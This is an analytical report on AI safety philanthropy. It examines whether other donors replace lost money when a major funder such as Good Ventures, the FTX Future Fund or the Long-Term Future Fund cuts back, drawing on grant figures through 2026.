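Coefficient thinks outside donors can already do more good with an extra dollar than Good Ventures can. It wrote in October 2025 that it could usually point these donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the least valuable ones Good Ventures still chose to make. Outside donors can support groups that Good Ventures won't, and policy groups may be more persuasive if their funders share their politics or come from the same region.

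Many grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any one source. If a grantee has reached its limit on money from Good Ventures, a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. This gives outside donors a good reason to support the grantee. A cut could remove that reason, because once Good Ventures is giving less than the grantee would accept, another donor's dollar no longer brings in a second one from Good Ventures.

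Coefficient is trying to recruit donors, so it has a reason to make these opportunities sound attractive. Its estimate also predates most of its 2026 expansion, which may have changed how valuable its marginal grants are. But if the estimate is roughly right, other donors would have little reason to replace the first grants Coefficient cut, because they could do more good elsewhere. They would have a much stronger reason to respond if Coefficient halved its giving, because it would then have to cut some of its better grants too.

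## What happened when AI safety funders cut back before?

Since 2022, one large AI safety funder has collapsed, the largest has stopped paying for certain kinds of work, and a long-running fund for small grants has closed. Most of the evidence here comes from cuts, but some comes from joint funding in 2026, when donors were giving more. The field was growing for much of this time, so money that arrived after a cut was not necessarily a response to it.

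### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100m and $1bn in its first year on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. By June it had spent $132m on 262 grants and investments (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). The fund's grants database implies that about $32m had gone to AI safety by August. These grants included $1.5m to Cornell University and $1.25m to the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*.

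Grantees had no warning when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the FTX Future Fund's staff resigned at about the same time. The staff wrote in their resignation letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Reynolds (2022), *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). An anonymous source in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* put the unpaid grants at about $90m across all causes.

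One of the people who lost money was Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. He was expecting $158,000 from the fund. His college gave him until 31 January, less than three months after the collapse, to find another source. He found none and left the next day, after asking the university to hold his place for the rest of the year.

Some FTX grantees couldn't keep money they had already received. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order people to return payments a company made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. 1Day Sooner, a health nonprofit, received $350,000 in August 2022 and held off spending it. Other grantees had to find money to repay grants they had already spent, which could leave them worse off than if FTX had simply stopped giving.

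FTX's bankruptcy estate recovered about $70m from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*. *EV updates* reports that Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects connected with effective altruism, paid the estate $26.8m, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. These sums cover FTX's donations to all causes, so they don't show how much AI safety lost. The deadline for new claims didn't pass until November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Some grantees therefore spent two years unsure whether they would have to return their money.

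### Who helped the Future Fund's grantees?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from grantees whom FTX hadn't paid and from those who wanted to return their grants. It aimed to reply within six weeks but warned that it might turn down a sizeable share, because its standard for new grants was rising. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered emergency grants of less than $10,000 and later stopped accepting applications.

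Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, less than 1% of the $90m. It also supported some affected organisations but recorded those grants under its other programmes, so its total support was larger.

Bastian Stern, who worked at Open Philanthropy, said other donors could either add to its budget for these grantees, "effectively funging us", or ask it to forward them applications. The second option was more likely to bring the grantees extra money, because a gift to that budget might only free Open Philanthropy's money for other grants.

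Open Philanthropy also held back at first, pausing most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and related work in November 2022 while it decided how to respond. Karnofsky (2023) explains in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that staff then ranked nearly all the grants Open Philanthropy had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, together with some from funders connected to FTX, and chose a cut-off that they could afford to maintain.

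About 40% of Open Philanthropy's past grants, measured in dollars, would clearly have met the new standard, and another 30% would have met it under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have met it overall. FTX's collapse therefore also hurt some groups that had never received its money. If, for example, Open Philanthropy kept its budget at $100m and spent $55m on the kinds of grant it had made before, it could give the other $45m to former FTX grantees and new applicants. Those groups would gain $45m, but Open Philanthropy's existing grantees would lose the same amount, so the replacement rate for the field would be zero.

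In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), says its giving to reduce catastrophic risks hadn't "increased much yet" in 2023. He explains that Open Philanthropy had concentrated on hiring more grantmakers so that it could give more later.

Open Philanthropy's flat budget doesn't prove that it replaced none of FTX's money. In an earlier review, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022. Without FTX's collapse, it might have cut its giving to AI safety, or it might have increased it, since Karnofsky says its spending had been rising. The replacement rate could therefore be above or below zero.

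The collapse gave Open Philanthropy a reason to give more in the long run. It had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, so it now expected less than half as much future money for these causes. Berger describes its usual assumption that the value of a field's funding grows with its logarithm:

value of one more dollar ∝ 1 ÷ total funding

If total funding halves, one more dollar does twice as much good. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy decided that catastrophic risks should receive more of its extra money if it could find good enough grants.

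It later gave much more to AI safety, but ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and Berger lists the new interest in AI as another reason for the change. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later giving replaced FTX's money.

The fraud at FTX was weak evidence about the quality of the research it had funded. But Berger writes that Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some funding in that period. So donors may have become more cautious about the Future Fund's grantees because of how the fund had chosen them, even if they thought no worse of AI safety itself.

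### Good Ventures stops funding some kinds of work

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding several kinds of work but remained the field's largest funder. In March of that year, Berger had written that the couple were becoming more involved in Open Philanthropy's decisions, including some that its staff had previously made alone. This helps explain how a group could lose its grant even if the staff still rated it highly, but not why the couple stopped funding these particular kinds of work.

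In January 2025 Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, listed the kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding:

| Kind of work | Todd's examples |
|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation |
| Problems beyond making AI follow human intentions | Digital sentience, regulation of explosive economic growth |
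| The "rationality" community, which grew up around the LessWrong forum | Lightcone Infrastructure, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Outreach to high-school students | Non-Trivial |

Todd also listed work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not funding fully, for other reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire staff to assess technical research, so he thought it was probably giving too little to nonprofits such as FAR.AI.

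Todd guessed that many of these organisations had access to only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money. He had just helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and estimated that these organisations had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants.

Under Berger's logarithmic assumption, we can turn these guesses into a rough replacement rate. Suppose Good Ventures had supplied $75 of every $100 these groups received. If nobody replaced any of it, their funding would fall to a quarter and the standard would become four times as high. A standard 1.5 to 3 times as high implies that they still had $33 to $67. Other donors, who used to give $25, must have added $8 to $42 of the lost $75, a replacement rate of about 0.1 to 0.6.

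This range is rough. It assumes that Good Ventures supplied the same share of these groups' money as it did of the whole field's, and that the groups had previously faced the same standard as everyone else. Some of them had probably never received money from Good Ventures. But Todd compared groups in the same grant round, so growth in the field is less likely to distort his estimate than it would be to distort a comparison between years.

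SFF did give more. The round Todd worked on allocated over $19m, above its target of $5m to $15m. Manifund reports that SFF's annual total rose from $33m in 2023 to $41m in 2024, then fell to $35m in 2025. Even if the 2024 increase was a response to Good Ventures' cutback, most of it lasted only a year. SFF also published a list of organisations that would have received more if it had given another $5m or $10m.

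Todd wrote that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had a "major funding shortfall". It was still operating in 2026, when it launched Lightcone Commons, a service that normally keeps 3% of what donors give through it. On an expected first round of $45m, that would be at most $1.35m. Moskovitz is one of the donors, so some of his money may now support Lightcone indirectly. The fees don't show how much of its old funding Lightcone replaced, because it must also pay for the new service and may have cut its other spending.

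Some of the other work found specialist funders. Macroscopic supports research on the welfare of AI systems, and Longview has run a private fund for work on whether AI systems could be sentient. Astralis now funds the Simon Institute, an international AI policy organization that Todd had suggested to donors. These funders might have supported the same work even without the cutbacks. Manifund lists no similar specialist for high-school outreach, where Non-Trivial was $1m short of its budget.

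### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had made small grants since 2017, many to independent researchers and new projects. Through 2024 it gave $5m to $6m a year in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it gave $1.2m in 20 grants, and it closed in August 2026.

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund's main problem was a lack of money. *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, 2023) used fictional examples to describe the most promising applications the fund was turning down for that reason. When the fund closed, it had about $3.7m left, enough for three more years at its 2025 rate. Its outgoing managers said they had closed it partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. So the fall in grants wasn't simply the result of donors leaving, and an extra donation in 2025 might not have reversed it.

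Applicants had no clear date for when the money would end. They could keep applying while the fund made fewer and fewer grants, and might not have realised they needed to look elsewhere. Three newer funders now offer some of the same support.

| Funder | Size of grants | Giving by 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | $5m–$6m a year through 2024, then $1.2m in 2025 |
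| BlueDot | Up to $20,000 for quick grants, up to $200,000 for others | About $9.1m in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | No fixed size | About $45m expected from its first round |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | No grants published |

BlueDot has given more in 2026 than the LTFF used to give in a year, but much of the money pays for different things. By 1 November it had made 1,181 quick grants averaging about $3,000, well below the LTFF's usual minimum. Its 95 grants to people changing careers, which averaged about $59,000, are closer to the LTFF's, but a researcher who already works full-time on AI safety and needs another year's salary may not qualify for one. BlueDot has also taken over Coefficient's programme for career changers, so some of its grants replace Coefficient's instead of the LTFF's.

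In 2025, the LTFF's giving fell by about $4m, while BlueDot made only 17 grants, worth less than $10,000 in total. BlueDot didn't start giving on a large scale until 2026.

Lightcone Commons took over the LTFF's unfinished applications, which makes it the most direct replacement. Caleb Parikh, who had helped run the LTFF, is one of its evaluators. The LTFF is putting about $2m of its remaining money into the first round, but this is the LTFF's last spending and shouldn't count as new money from other donors. Lightcone Commons hadn't published its decisions by 1 November, so it was too early to tell how many of the LTFF's applicants had succeeded.

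The Transformative AI Fund has the same parent organisation as the LTFF and makes grants of the same size. But it started with only about $0.9m, which came from the LTFF, and was still trying to raise more. Manifund's figure of $4m for 2026 is roughly what the LTFF had left when it closed, most of which was for existing applicants. The figure therefore doesn't show that the new fund will make up for the annual fall in the LTFF's giving.

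Many small projects were still looking for money in 2026. A new programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1m from a single donor, and supported 33 of them with about $30,000 each. Lightcone's fund for research on corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction) supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Some of the rejected projects were probably weak, so these figures don't show how many good ones went without support.

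### Money that ran out or never came

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with just over $10m, spent most of it in 2024 and 2025, and announced its last grantees in December 2025. The Forum says it will use the remaining money for narrowly defined projects. Unlike the LTFF, the fund never had a regular annual budget, so the end of its grants may not mean that AI companies have become less willing to pay for outside research.

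Some companies now support other programmes. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and three partners offered up to $10m for research on the safety of groups of AI systems, with awards of up to $1m. The total roughly matches the Forum's original fund, but the programme covers a narrower subject. The partners hadn't announced any winners by 1 November, almost a year after the Forum's last awards.

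The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it would give $20m a year to AI safety. In January 2025, Todd mentioned it as an example of new donors starting to make larger grants. Manifund reports that the money doesn't seem to have materialised and that the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

If the $20m had arrived in 2025, it would have increased giving by funders other than Coefficient by about 13%. Grantees had never received this money, so its absence wasn't a cut. But a donor who expected the Navigation Fund to cover a gap might have given elsewhere. The nuclear field had a similar disappointment because Longview's planned $10m a year depended on FTX.

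### Government programmes

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards industry standards and national security. The institute mainly tested AI systems and wrote guidance, while outside researchers got most of their public money from other agencies, so the change affected the government's own work more than those researchers' budgets. A new grant can't easily replace a government body's authority or its access to unreleased AI systems.

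The National Science Foundation offered universities and other American nonprofits $20m for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the money, so a cut by a philanthropic funder could also have reduced what looked like government support.

AI Forge, which the foundation now runs with DARPA and in cooperation with CAISI, covers some of the same subjects. Seven awards a year, at about $1.5m each, would match the earlier programme's $10m. But independent nonprofits can't apply to the current call, and the awards last only a year, while an American PhD usually takes five or more.

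Britain's Alignment Project could help researchers who have lost American grants, if they are eligible, but paying for research doesn't replace testing by the US government. It is also unclear whether public money replaced private money in the project, or the reverse, because its funders don't publish how much each gave.

Federal science funding fell sharply in 2025, but agencies rarely report AI safety as a separate item. Much of the research goes by other names, such as "robustness" or "trustworthy AI". A university laboratory may therefore have lost a grant that supported safety research even though no programme with "safety" in its title closed.

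### Joint funding in 2026

Donors to AI safety have recently made some of their gifts conditional on what others give. Jaan Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10m if other donors together provided $10m. The launch announcement listed tentative pledges of about $14.3m from other donors, including $5m from Moskovitz.

Without Moskovitz, the other pledges came to about $9.3m, slightly less than Tallinn required. If Moskovitz had pulled out at that stage and nobody else had stepped in, the round could have lost his $5m and Tallinn's $10m:

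replacement rate = −$10m ÷ $5m = −2

In practice, Tallinn could have waived the condition or given the $10m to the same groups another way. Two anonymous donors had also pledged "$3m+" and "$2m+", which might have covered the shortfall. The round is now expected to reach $45m, so losing one $5m pledge would no longer leave the condition unmet.

Tallinn has used a different condition for a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect each other's security. He will give at least $5m, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5m. If another funder withdrew $2m that he was matching, his contribution would fall by $1m, a replacement rate of −0.5.

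These conditions give other donors a good reason to contribute, because their money brings in more. They also reduce the risk that everyone waits for someone else to pay. But they can make a cut worse if a donor leaves and nobody replaces them. The effect on the field would be smaller if Tallinn spent the unused money on other AI safety work.

Moskovitz became the first donor to fund an SFF round alongside Tallinn, and his arrival doesn't seem to have led Tallinn to give less. Tallinn is providing $34.1m of the main 2026 round, about the same as SFF's total for 2025, and Moskovitz is adding $29m. Tallinn has also offered at least $15m to Lightcone Commons and the inspection prize. However, Tallinn might have given SFF even more if Moskovitz hadn't joined, and Tallinn's response to a new donor doesn't show whether he would replace Moskovitz's share if Moskovitz left.

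A shared process can also lead two donors to withdraw together. In October 2026, SFF cancelled the rest of its support for one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable, and said its funders would not pay the remainder of the recommended grant. The researcher's round had two wealthy donors, and this one decision ended support from both.

About 40 people can also approve SFF's "Speculation Grants" without waiting for its next main round. Their combined budget has grown from $4m when the programme started to about $20m, which could help many small organisations survive until other funders decide what to do. But this money might disappear too if SFF's own donors cut back.

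### What can a growing field show?

The LTFF's giving fell by about $4m between 2024 and 2025, less than 1% of the roughly $566m that Manifund's funders gave in 2025. Ordinary changes in one large funder's budget could easily hide the response to a cut of that size, so the field's rising total can't show whether anyone replaced the LTFF's money. It would be more useful to know what happened to the people the LTFF would otherwise have funded.

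Evidence from the years after FTX's collapse has the same problem on a larger scale. A former Future Fund grantee who won a large grant in 2025 may have benefited from the new interest in AI, without any donor trying to replace FTX's money. We could therefore infer little from that grant about what would happen if Coefficient cut its giving while other donors were losing money.

The best evidence on the FTX collapse comes from the first year, before most of the later growth. Open Philanthropy helped some grantees, but its total giving to reduce catastrophic risks hardly rose, and its pause in grantmaking delayed other applications. Its own assets had also fallen sharply, as other donors' might if AI share prices collapsed. Its response suggests that grantees shouldn't count on much new money in the first year after a sudden cut, even if the remaining funder cares about the field and later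 gives more.

These cases also differ from a dominant funder leaving completely. The Future Fund lasted less than a year, so many of its grantees had other support or hadn't started the work it had promised to fund. Good Ventures stopped funding only some kinds of work, and the LTFF was small enough for a few donors to replace. MacArthur's exit was closer to what would happen if Coefficient left AI safety, but nuclear security had far fewer wealthy new donors.

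A researcher could learn more by following individual grantees. Manifund's database of more than 4,900 dated AI safety grants could help show which of the Future Fund's grantees found new support, when, and from whom. A researcher could also compare grantees FTX had already paid with those still waiting, though imperfectly, because some of the paid grantees later had to return the money. The unpaid grantees lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their work, so what they raised later would be better evidence of replacement than the growth of the field as a whole.
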